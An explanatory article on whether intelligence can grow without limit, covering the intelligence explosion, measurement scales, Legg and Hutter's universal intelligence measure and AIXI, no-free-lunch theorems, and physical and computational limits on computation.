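# Whether intelligence can grow without limit

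## What would unlimited growth in intelligence mean?

Many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use "intelligence" to mean the ability to reach goals and solve problems across a wide range of situations. The question of whether it can grow without limit applies equally to machines, people, organisations and minds that nobody has built yet. Some possible limits would follow from logic and the theory of computation, others from physics, and others from the nature of intelligence itself.

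The current debate goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an "intelligence explosion". Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists early and partial instances of this feedback, including AI systems that help write the code of newer AI systems. Good's argument explains how rapid growth might begin, but not whether or where it would stop. That is hard to settle partly because "intelligence" covers several quantities that can grow separately.

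### Capability, learning efficiency, speed, knowledge and power

A system's capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks it can complete. Its learning efficiency is how much new skill it gains from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as learning efficiency and treats skill as merely its product. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks that neither could prepare for, the more intelligent one under this definition is the one that ends up with more skill.

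A developer can raise a system's capability without raising its learning efficiency. With enough practice or enough hand-coded knowledge, a slow learner can reach a very high score on a given task. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which was superb at chess but unable to do anything else. So a limit on learning efficiency would not by itself limit capability, since a system that had reached that limit might still go on learning.

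Economic models of AI research use "efficiency" to mean something else, output per unit of computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates this from capability, which in that model is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform. Older models combine the two into one number. Tadepalli objects that such models imply that a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. However, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, think that a large organisation of copies of an AI system could be much more capable than its members, though they accept that running more copies makes no single copy more intelligent.

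Speed is the quantity that people most easily mistake for intelligence, and Hutter uses a thought experiment to distinguish the two. In it, people live inside a simulation on a computer that becomes a thousand times faster. If their thoughts and surroundings all speed up by the same factor, they make the same decisions in the same order and cannot tell that anything has changed. They could detect the change only by observing the outside world, which would seem to have slowed down.

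If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation but gets fewer observations per hour of its own thinking. If only the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information per decision but has less time to reason. Hutter suspects that both kinds of gain are limited, because an agent with limited computing power can do only so much with more information, and perhaps more thinking can extract only so much from a fixed amount of information.

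The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports the computer scientist Toby Walsh's blunter version of the point, that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. This is a fair warning against equating speed with intelligence, but extra speed does make a system more capable when it has a procedure that can use the extra steps. A chess program usually finds better moves when it can search further ahead in the same three minutes, but a dog has no such procedure. Hutter notes that many AI algorithms give better results with more computation, although on realistic learning problems they tend to level off short of the best possible answer. He concludes that it is hard to draw a clean boundary between speed and intelligence.

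Ord points out that even an optimal reasoner would have to perform experiments to gain knowledge. Some experiments take a fixed amount of time. Genewein and colleagues mention those on the weather, living organisms, economies and societies, which cannot be sped up and which nobody can simulate precisely enough to avoid the wait.

Even an optimal reasoner would have limited power over the world. It could lose a game in which the other side starts with a large enough advantage, and it would need time and energy to rearrange matter, however good its plan. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with aids such as technological artifacts. This distinction complicates comparisons between machines and people, because people can do more with better tools, so "human level"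 changes as tools improve. Genewein and colleagues therefore specify the tools by date. To count as superintelligent in their sense, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They add that even a system that passed this test would not be all-powerful, and that it is hard to tell from known physical and mathematical limits whether it could, for example, cure ageing.

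### Three claims about a ceiling

A ceiling is a level on a given measure that no system of a given kind can exceed. Headroom is the distance between a present level, usually the human one, and the ceiling on the same measure. Someone who talks about the limits of intelligence may mean that there is no ceiling, that the ceiling is far above the human level, or that we are near it.

Games illustrate the differences. Tic-tac-toe has an optimal strategy that people can learn, and nobody can play more intelligently than that. Chess also has an optimal strategy, which is to follow every possible line of play to the end of the game, but the computation is far too large to carry out in practice. Players can therefore keep getting closer to perfect chess without any realistic prospect of reaching it. Hutter allows that the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, though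 probably not a perfect Go player. The real world is far richer than chess, and Hutter leaves open the possibility that a scale of intelligence suited to it has no upper limit.

People often use evidence about one of these claims to settle another. A proof that a best possible agent exists would refute "no ceiling" on the measure in question, but it would not be evidence for or against headroom. A machine that outdid people at every task would show that people had been below any ceiling that exists, but not whether one exists.

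Genewein and colleagues accept that intelligence has a theoretical limit, but they think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least where many systems work together. The limit is the highest score on the universal intelligence measure, which averages an agent's performance over all computable environments. Hutter is less sure how far below that limit humans are. He doubts that they are already near-optimal at achieving their goals but says he cannot rule it out.

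Chollet comes closest to arguing that the ceiling is near. In a post, he describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, and compares raising it to "making the ball rounder", which hardly matters once the ball is nearly spherical. Towell quotes the post in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* and mostly rejects it. Chollet's ratio measures learning efficiency, so he could be right about it while Genewein and colleagues are right about what large collections of machines will be able to do.

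### Endless growth, unbounded growth and explosions

Growth can go on forever and still never pass a fixed height. Take the sum

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ...

Each term covers half of the distance that remains to 1, so after *n* terms the total is 1 − 1/2ⁿ. There is always something left to add, and the total never passes 1. Now take

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ...

Here, too, the terms shrink towards zero, but their total eventually exceeds any number. The pair 1/3 + 1/4 comes to more than 1/2, because 1/3 is greater than 1/4. The next four terms, from 1/5 to 1/8, also add up to more than 1/2, as do the next eight, and doubling the size of the group each time adds more than 1/2 again without end.

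The sum that stays below 1 models open-ended growth, in which further improvement is always possible, even if the steps shrink. The other sum models unbounded growth, which eventually passes every finite level of the measure in use. Unbounded growth is always open-ended, but open-ended growth may be bounded, as with the chess player who forever approaches perfect play. The premise that "there will always be something more to discover" therefore establishes only open-ended growth, and it does not follow that intelligence has no limit. Shrinking gains do not show that there is a limit either, because the gains shrink in both sums.

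Unbounded growth can also be slow. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, but it needs more than 12,000 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. An intelligence explosion is a period of rapidly accelerating capability produced by AI systems that help to build more capable successors. The term describes how fast capability grows, not whether it has a limit. Capability could rise sharply within a few months and then reach a ceiling, or it could keep rising slowly without limit.

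*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, similarly observes that Good's original idea had more to do with how the explosion begins than with how far it goes. Ord, who studies the mathematics of the most explosive cases, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to follow the equations to infinity. People in the field usually expect a curve that climbs steeply and then flattens. If it flattens many orders of magnitude above its starting point, the climb would still be an explosion by any ordinary standard.

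### The choice of scale

Intelligence has no agreed scale, and a change of scale can turn bounded growth into unbounded growth. If a measure of intelligence, *I*, runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect player, one could instead report 1/(1 − *I*), a change Hutter considers. Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the new number grows without limit as *I* approaches 1, even though the players and their order stay the same.

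Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since an extra 0.001 looks like a tiny improvement wherever it occurs. He also sees a case for the other view, because among nearly perfect agents a tiny advantage might decide which survives, as split seconds decide a race. The better scale may then depend on whether one cares about the quality of the play or its consequences.

Chess ratings show the same effect. The Elo system uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict how they will score against each other. Its scale is logarithmic, so each additional 400 points of lead multiplies the odds by ten. Here is one player who keeps improving against an opponent who does not, measured on three scales.

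| Lead in Elo points | Odds against the opponent | Expected share of the points |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

If these steps come at equal intervals, the player's Elo score rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially, and the player's share of the points rises ever more slowly because it cannot pass 100%. Ord complains that researchers describe progress in computer chess as merely linear, which is true of Elo scores but not of the odds.

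Some changes of scale affect whether growth is bounded, while others affect only its apparent pace. If a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm, so switching between odds and Elo changes only the apparent pace. Ord calls two measures "similar" when unbounded growth in either implies unbounded growth in the other. Odds and percentages are not similar in this sense, and neither are *I* and 1/(1 − *I*).

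Ord's own example is mean time between failures, the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If this is counted in tasks rather than hours, the arithmetic is the same as Hutter's. A system that is right 90% of the time fails about once in 10 tasks, and one that is right 99.9% of the time fails about once in 1,000. At 100%, the average number of tasks between failures is infinite, which means only that the system no longer makes mistakes at tasks of that kind. Ord thinks that the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, behaves somewhat like this. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system can complete with a given chance of success. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the sort of computer work in the test, but a system could have that and still lack creativity, or need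 far more examples than a person does to learn something new.

A single number may also not be enough to measure intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against ranking minds on a single scale, because AI systems are likely to combine superhuman abilities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. Intelligence might then keep growing without limit in one domain long after it has stopped growing in another.

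Whether intelligence has a limit depends as much on the kind of system as on the measure. In a conversation transcribed as *Is (Artificial) Intelligence Unbounded?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the AI researcher Paul Christiano whether intelligence has an upper bound. Christiano answered that a fixed amount of computation allows only finitely many sequences of operations, so one of them must be the best, whatever "best" means. If computation and program length are unlimited, he thought there is probably no upper bound. But there is also an optimal way to behave for any given goal, which is a bound of another kind, although working out that behaviour would take far too long for anything in the physical universe to reach it.

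Ord adds that narrower classes of system have their own limits. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of what another design could do with the same computing power. We can therefore say whether intelligence is bounded only for a specific measure and kind of system.

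## Is there a highest possible intelligence in theory?

On the universal intelligence measure there is a highest possible score, and a precisely defined agent attains it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from common definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned that into a formula:

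Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The Greek capital upsilon, Υ, stands for the agent's score.

### What the formula means

The agent, π, can be anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far, such as a program, a person at a keyboard, or a rule that no computer could follow. The environment, μ, is whatever the agent has to deal with. In each round, the environment supplies an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. Because the environment determines what earns a reward, the same framework covers winning a game, solving a puzzle and guessing how a coin will land.

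V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. The usual alternative is to discount future rewards at a fixed rate, but this limits how far ahead an agent benefits from planning. They object that for any such limit, some task requires planning further ahead. Planning five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe, for example, but not for chess.

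The symbol Σ adds up the agent's results over all computable environments, those that a computer program can describe, including ones that involve chance. There are infinitely many of them, so they cannot all have the same weight. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas the record of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of program halves the environment's weight, so an environment that needs 10 more bits gets 1/1,024 of the weight.

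This preference for short programs is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter point out that ordinary intelligence tests rely on it too. Someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and then 58 for k = 5.

All scores lie between 0 and 1, because no environment yields more than 1 and the weights add up to no more than 1. A different scale could remove that bound, but it would not change which agent scores highest.

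### Two agents in three environments

Suppose an agent has two buttons, left and right, and can press ten times. Each correct press earns 0.1. In the "left" environment, the left button is always correct. In "alternation", adapted from an example by Legg and Hutter, the correct button is the one the agent did not press last time, and the first press earns nothing. In "code", the agent has to match the sequence RRLRRRLLRR. The program lengths below are invented, but the "code" program has to be longer because it contains the whole sequence.

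One agent is a learner that starts with the right button, repeats any press that earned a reward, and switches buttons after any press that did not. The other is a memoriser that enters RRLRRRLLRR whatever happens.

| Environment | Program length | Weight | Learner | Memoriser | Best possible agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Alternation | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
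| Code | 13 bits | 1/8,192 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.144 | 0.063 | 0.181 |

The memoriser is perfect at "code", but this adds only about 0.0001 to its total. The chess computer Deep Blue has the same problem. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off, because that program can learn a little in almost any environment.

The agent in the last column presses left first. If it gets a reward, it must be in "left", so it keeps pressing left. Otherwise it presses right, left and right, which are correct in both remaining environments. On the fifth press the two environments require different buttons, and the agent presses left because "alternation" has 512 times the weight of "code". If it gets no reward, it must be in "code", and it enters the rest of the sequence correctly.

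The most intelligent agent on this measure has the highest weighted total, but a less intelligent agent can still beat it in a particular environment, as the memoriser does in "code". Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a stranger hands you a $10 note each time you answer "yes", but shoots you if you say it in the 13th round. An intelligent player would notice the pattern, say "yes" in that round and be shot, while a less intelligent player who missed the pattern might survive.

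### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The best agent for the full set of environments works the same way, but with infinitely many possibilities to consider. It learns by Solomonoff induction, a method Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s for predicting the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. The method takes every program that could have produced the digits so far, gives each one a weight that halves with every bit of its length, and predicts the next digit by weighted vote. Short programs dominate at first, but each program is dropped once it gets a digit wrong, so a long program can take over after the shorter ones have failed. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that if a program generates the sequence without using chance, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity.

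Solomonoff's predictor has no effect on what it predicts. In the late 1990s Hutter extended the method to agents whose actions affect their environment, and called the result AIXI. At each step AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights them as above, works out all the ways events might continue, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

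AIXI attains the maximum almost by definition. An agent's score is its expected total reward in an environment picked at random with these same weights, and AIXI always chooses the action that maximises this expectation. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from the equations for AIXI, so AIXI's top score is not independent evidence that the measure captures intelligence. They also cite a theorem that AIXI's performance converges to the optimum in many standard classes of problem, but Leike and Hutter note that the theorem does not apply to the class of all computable environments.

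No computer can run AIXI. Finding the shortest program that produces something requires knowing which shorter candidates would eventually produce it, and no general procedure can tell whether a running program will ever finish. Legg (2008) says in *Machine Super Intelligence* that the theory assumes infinite computing power, and that the practical methods derived from it by then were far weaker. The measure is also incomputable. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that it can be computed only asymptotically, which makes it hard to build a practical test from it.

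AIXI is even further out of reach than perfect chess, which would only take enough computing power. No program can compute AIXI's choices, however much time it has.

If there is a highest possible intelligence, how close humans are to it is a separate question. Hutter leaves open that they are near it, because behaviour that once looked irrational has often made sense when judged against the appropriate goal. But he sees no good reason why humans should be close even to the top of the biological scale. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not do much better than some learning algorithms in arbitrary complex environments, because the human brain is specialised for the human senses. They had no experiments to settle the question.

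### Better and better computable agents

No computable agent can equal AIXI, but Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can get as close as one likes. For any number *k*, a finite table could list what AIXI would do in every situation that could arise in its first *k* steps, and a program can follow any finite table. Their version of the measure discounts later rewards, so if *k* is large enough, whatever happens afterwards makes almost no difference to the score. The table exists mathematically, although nobody could compile it.

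It follows that there is no best computable agent. Every computable agent falls short of AIXI by some amount, and some other computable agent always comes closer. The intelligence of computable agents can therefore keep increasing without ever reaching AIXI's level, which is the upper limit.

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows what such improvement requires. It considers programs that read the beginning of a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. These programs have unlimited time, memory and data, and to learn a sequence they only have to eventually stop making mistakes.

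Even so, no predictor learns every computable sequence. Given any predictor, one can generate a sequence that it always gets wrong by running it at each step and writing down the opposite digit. For example, if a predictor starts with 0 and afterwards repeats the last digit of the sequence, the result is 1, 0, 1, 0, .... The predictor gets every digit wrong, even though the sequence is a simple alternating pattern. A more sophisticated predictor leads to a less obvious sequence, but the program that generates the sequence is still only slightly longer than the predictor. Adding randomness does not help, because one can write down whichever digit the predictor gives the lower probability, and the predictor will then do no better than guessing.

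It also follows that a powerful predictor must be complex. Suppose a predictor could learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 1,000 bits, but its own program was much shorter. The sequence it cannot learn would then also have a complexity below 1,000 bits, which is a contradiction. The predictor therefore needs a program of about 1,000 bits. Legg shows that a predictor only slightly more complex than a given level can learn every sequence up to that level. The same limits apply to agents that act, since they have to predict which actions will bring rewards.

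If we measure predictors by the level of complexity up to which they can learn everything, intelligence can grow without limit, and each additional bit of complexity requires roughly one more bit of program. The universal intelligence measure does have an upper limit, because it gives complex environments so little weight that being able to handle more of them eventually adds almost nothing to the score.

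Legg's third result is that, for large enough *n*, a formal system (a set of axioms and rules of inference) cannot prove that any particular predictor can learn every sequence up to complexity *n*. If it could, a program could search through the system's proofs until it found such a proof, then print the predictor. The program could be short, since it would contain only the rules of the system and the number *n*, and even a million takes only 20 bits to write down. But the predictor would have a complexity of about *n* bits, and a short program cannot print something that complex.

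Legg's argument is related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For reasonable choices of formal system, he puts the threshold at a complexity on the order of 1,000. Predictors above that threshold exist, and somebody might build one, but nobody could prove within the system how powerful it was. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

These limits probably matter less in practice than they seem to, because the sequences that force predictors to be complex are also extremely slow to compute. Legg proves that one simple predictor eventually learns every sequence whose *n*th digit some program can produce in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large enough *n*. For the 100th digit, this allows more than 10³⁰ steps. The simple predictor is also too slow to be practical, so real agents are likely to run short of time and data long before they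 reach the limits Legg describes.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in or, in the theory, on the "reference machine" that runs it. This hardly matters for prediction, because any general-purpose machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length. Changing the machine therefore changes every complexity, and the number of prediction errors, by at most a constant.

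Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no such protection. To illustrate with the earlier example, suppose we choose a machine with the sequence RRLRRRLLRR built in, so that "code" needs only 3 bits while "left" needs 13 and "alternation" 14. The learner now scores 0.075 and the memoriser 0.125, which reverses their order.

In the general case, Leike and Hutter start with any computable way of behaving and construct a reference machine that gives great weight to an environment where any departure from that behaviour means zero reward for ever. AIXI follows the behaviour as long as it expects this to bring more than a negligible reward, so it never learns whether departing would really have that result. If the behaviour is bad enough, this version of AIXI scores close to the minimum when measured with an ordinary reference machine. Conversely, any computable agent, even one that does nothing,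 can score arbitrarily close to the maximum with a suitable reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence".

Each reference machine still has a highest possible score, but which agents come near it depends on the machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that could be used to exclude contrived ones. One could require short translation programs to and from some standard machine, but which machines qualified would then depend on the choice of standard.

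Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore designed an agent whose average performance approaches the optimum on any reference machine. But it has to try actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

Some critics reject the weighting altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decision-making in a wide range of environments, but not the appeal to Occam's razor. But any replacement weighting would also have to favour some environments over others, because infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to 1.

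### The no-free-lunch theorems

Equal weights are possible if the number of environments is finite, but then no agent is better than any other. Suppose the environments are the 1,024 possible ten-press codes, all equally likely. Whatever happened on earlier presses, the left button is correct on the next press in exactly half of the remaining codes. Every agent therefore averages 0.5, including the learner, the memoriser and one that always presses left.

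This is a small example of the "no free lunch" theorems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version for programs that learn to label objects from examples. If every possible labelling is equally likely, all algorithms have the same expected error, which is one half when there are two labels. People often use the theorem to argue that no general-purpose learner can exist. If that were right, it would make little sense to speak of the highest possible general intelligence.

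The best reply is that the world is not an equal mixture of all possible problems. Such a mixture would be almost entirely noise. Fewer than one in 1,000 strings of any given length can be produced by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the learning problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that the built-in preferences of neural networks fit this structure well. The paper also cites earlier work showing that a preference for simplicity is enough for learning when the data are simple.

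Some learners are better than others in a world with structure. But on this view, the highest possible intelligence depends on the world, and the best learner for ours need not be AIXI on any particular reference machine. Leike and Hutter prove that comparing agents across all computable environments, without weighting them, does not identify a best agent either. For every agent, however foolish, some environments reward exactly what it does and punish everything else, so no rival can do at least as well in every environment and better in some.

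### The best program for a fixed amount of computation

Christiano's argument that some program must be best for a fixed amount of computation avoids most of these difficulties. It does not need Occam's razor, and the best program is one that a computer could run, although which program is best still depends on the measure.

Any limit on program length and running time sets a maximum intelligence, and relaxing the limit can raise that maximum but not lower it. Christiano says in *Is (Artificial) Intelligence Unbounded?* that without any such limits, the best behaviour would almost certainly involve simulating every universe the agent might be in. He guesses that the time required would grow double-exponentially.

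A best program for a given budget may be impossible to find, even though it must exist. There are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits, far too many to test one by one.

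## What do physics and computation rule out?

For any given amount of computation, there is a best program, and physics limits the amount available. That limit is extremely remote, but others are much closer: some problems take exponentially more work as they grow, small errors ruin long-range predictions, and nobody can learn certain facts without observing the world.

### Energy, speed and size

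The table compares the human brain and a common AI chip with three physical limits. The figures for the brain are rough and assume 20 watts of power and 100 billion neurons, each with 10,000 connections that carry an average of one signal a second. The chip is Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, which performs about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second on 700 watts. Newer chips do better, but not by enough to affect the comparison.

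| | Brain | AI chip | Physical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per signal or operation | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules | 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules | 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit |
| Signals or operations per second | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴⁰ per kilogram of ordinary matter |
| Signal speed | up to about 100 m/s | 2 × 10⁸ m/s in optical fibre between chips | 3 × 10⁸ m/s |

The physicist Rolf Landauer derived the energy limit, showing that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat. *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree), *T* is the temperature above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature (300 kelvin, or 27°C), the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A signal in the brain takes about 7 million times as much, and an operation on the chip about 240 million times as much. The real gaps are smaller, because each signal or operation involves many steps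 that each erase a bit.

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, not to computing itself. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) illustrates the difference with two operations. NOT is reversible because it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so you can always recover the input from the output. AND gives 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so you can't tell from an output of 0 which of the three it was. The lost information has to go somewhere, and it ends up as heat. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done with reversible steps, so in principle computing requires no minimum amount of energy. In practice every computer makes errors, and removing them takes energy.

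*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) argues that today's semiconductor technology is a serious and perhaps insurmountable barrier to superintelligence, because it is orders of magnitude less energy-efficient than the brain. On the figures above, the chip uses 35 times as much energy per operation, though the comparison depends on how many operations a signal in the brain counts as. Either way, this limit applies to one technology, and the brain shows that more efficient computation is physically possible.

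*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (Okanohara, 2026) proposes a limit on learning that resembles those in thermodynamics. The theory considers all the models that a training process could produce from different starting points and different orders of the training data. Training moves this collection of possible models through the space of parameter settings. The "entropy production" is at least *W*², where *W* is a kind of average distance the collection has to move. If every model had to move a distance of 3, the entropy production would be at least 9, and any detour would increase it.

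The main theorem assumes that a model in training drifts steadily towards better settings, with random noise of constant average strength added. Real training only roughly fits this description. Entropy production in this theory measures movement rather than heat, so the theorem does not set a minimum on the electricity training uses. Okanohara also says that the theorem does not restrict which models training can eventually reach. The proposal therefore concerns how much entropy production is needed to learn in a finite time, and would not limit intelligence even if it is right.

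Energy also limits speed. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy *E* needs at least πħ/2*E* to change from one distinguishable state to another, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. It can therefore perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations a second. Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer using all the energy in its mass could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more components does not raise this limit, because each component then runs proportionally slower.

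Such a computer would be very hard to build. Its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion, and even with one error in ten billion operations, it would have to get rid of 4 × 10²⁶ watts of heat, slightly more than the Sun's output. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* lowers the bound by three orders of magnitude for parallel computation and nine for serial computation.

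Lloyd's more conservative estimate is about 10⁴⁰ operations a second per kilogram, for ordinary matter that stores one bit in each atomic nucleus. Gravity makes little difference to this estimate. The brain and the chip are about 25 orders of magnitude below it. Lloyd counts the simplest logical steps, and a multiplication may take thousands of them, but adjusting for this closes only a small part of the gap.

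Signal delays also limit large computers. Light travels only 15 centimetres during one tick of a 2-gigahertz processor. A message takes at least a microsecond, or 2,000 ticks, to cross a data centre 300 metres long. A bigger computer can do more work in total, but its parts have to do much of that work without receiving data from each other. Lloyd notes that reading all the memory of a computer with 10²³ bits would take thousands of years at 10¹² bits a second, so the computer would have to read many bits in parallel.

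Signal delay limits how large a mind can be if it is to think fast and act as a unit, but a machine the size of a continent could still coordinate its parts as quickly as a brain does. At 10 metres a second, within the normal range for nerve fibres, a signal takes 15 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres across the brain. In the same time, a signal in an optical fibre covers 3,000 kilometres.

### The limits of neurons

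Brains become less efficient as they grow, long before they reach any of these limits. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011) explains that in most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, which lets each neuron connect to more of the others. But larger neurons sit further apart, so the axons (the fibres that carry their signals) have to be longer. The axons would also have to be thicker to keep signals from arriving late. Wiring therefore takes up a growing share of the brain as it gets bigger. Thicker axons also use more energy, and doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40% faster.

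The human brain's energy supply is already limited. The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of the body's energy at rest, and communication takes up 80% of the energy used in the cortex.

Primates partly avoid this problem, because most of their neurons are hardly larger in bigger brains. Humans fit 100 billion neurons into a brain of 1.4 kilograms. Scientific American reports that a rodent with as many neurons would need a brain of 45 kilograms if its brain scaled as rodent brains usually do.

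Shrinking neurons further would make them unreliable. Neurons generate signals with ion channels, protein valves that random heat motion can open. A neuron limits these errors by firing only when enough channels open together, but a thinner axon has room for fewer channels. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to work at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six accidental signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

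Laughlin doubts that these trade-offs set a hard limit on brain function, and expects diminishing returns instead. The trade-offs are specific to neurons. Chips have their own conflicts between size, noise and energy, but engineers can switch to a new technology, while evolution has to modify existing parts. Machines also aren't limited by the size of a birth canal or to 20 watts of power.

### Problems that grow exponentially

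Extra computing power helps little with a problem that takes 2ⁿ steps. A standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any of the 2ⁿ combinations of *n* yes-or-no choices meets every condition on a list. A machine that checks 10¹⁵ combinations a second can check every combination of 50 choices in about a second. A million times more computing power adds only about 20 choices in the same time, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. If the problem took *n*² steps instead, the same increase would multiply *n* by 1,000.

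Even if the whole universe had done nothing else since it began, it could not yet have checked every combination of 400 yes-or-no choices. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimated how many operations the universe can have performed in that time, and *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) gives the result as at most 10¹²⁰. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰.

However, a clever method may not need to check every combination. In 3-SAT, a version of the problem in which each condition requires at least one of three things to be true, the best algorithms have long needed only about 1.31ⁿ steps for n choices. With a million times more computing, they can handle about 50 more choices.

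Nobody knows how far such improvements can go. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, Allender and Williams (2025) found that a supposed proof that satisfiability requires nearly 2ⁿ steps rested on an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

Many researchers have relied on a weaker assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, under which every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both claimed in October 2026 that their AI systems had disproved it. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* explains that OpenAI's algorithm is subexponential, meaning its running time eventually grows more slowly than any exponential function of *n*. The running time still grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, so the result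 would not settle whether P equals NP.

A computer check of OpenAI's proof confirmed a slightly weaker time bound that would still refute the hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who formulated the hypothesis, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams, but at the end of October no outside experts had confirmed either company's claim. Even a correct proof might not help in practice, since a subexponential algorithm may be faster than the older ones only when *n* is enormous. But it would show how provisional this kind of limit is, because much of what people say about hard problems is based on the failure to find a better algorithm, not on well-tested physics as Landauer's and Lloyd's limits are.

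Some problems provably take exponential time, such as perfect play in chess when the board can be any size. But this result applies to the worst case, the hardest positions of each size, and Genewein and colleagues point out that approximate solutions often do well with far less computation than the worst case requires.

Many practical problems are easier because they have structure. Suppose a timetable involves 100 yes-or-no choices, but fixing 20 of them determines the other 80. There are then only 2²⁰ combinations to check, about a million, instead of 2¹⁰⁰. A program that uses this structure can solve the problem almost instantly, whereas checking all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations would take far too long to be practical.

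A good but imperfect answer may also be enough. A condition in 3-SAT, such as "A or B or not C", fails for only one of the eight combinations of true and false for A, B and C, so setting each variable by a coin toss meets seven eighths of the conditions on average. But Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger share is essentially as hard as solving the problem exactly, even when a perfect solution exists.

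Cryptographers look for problems without useful structure, in which a nearly correct key is useless. NDTV notes that the claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis does not directly break existing encryption.

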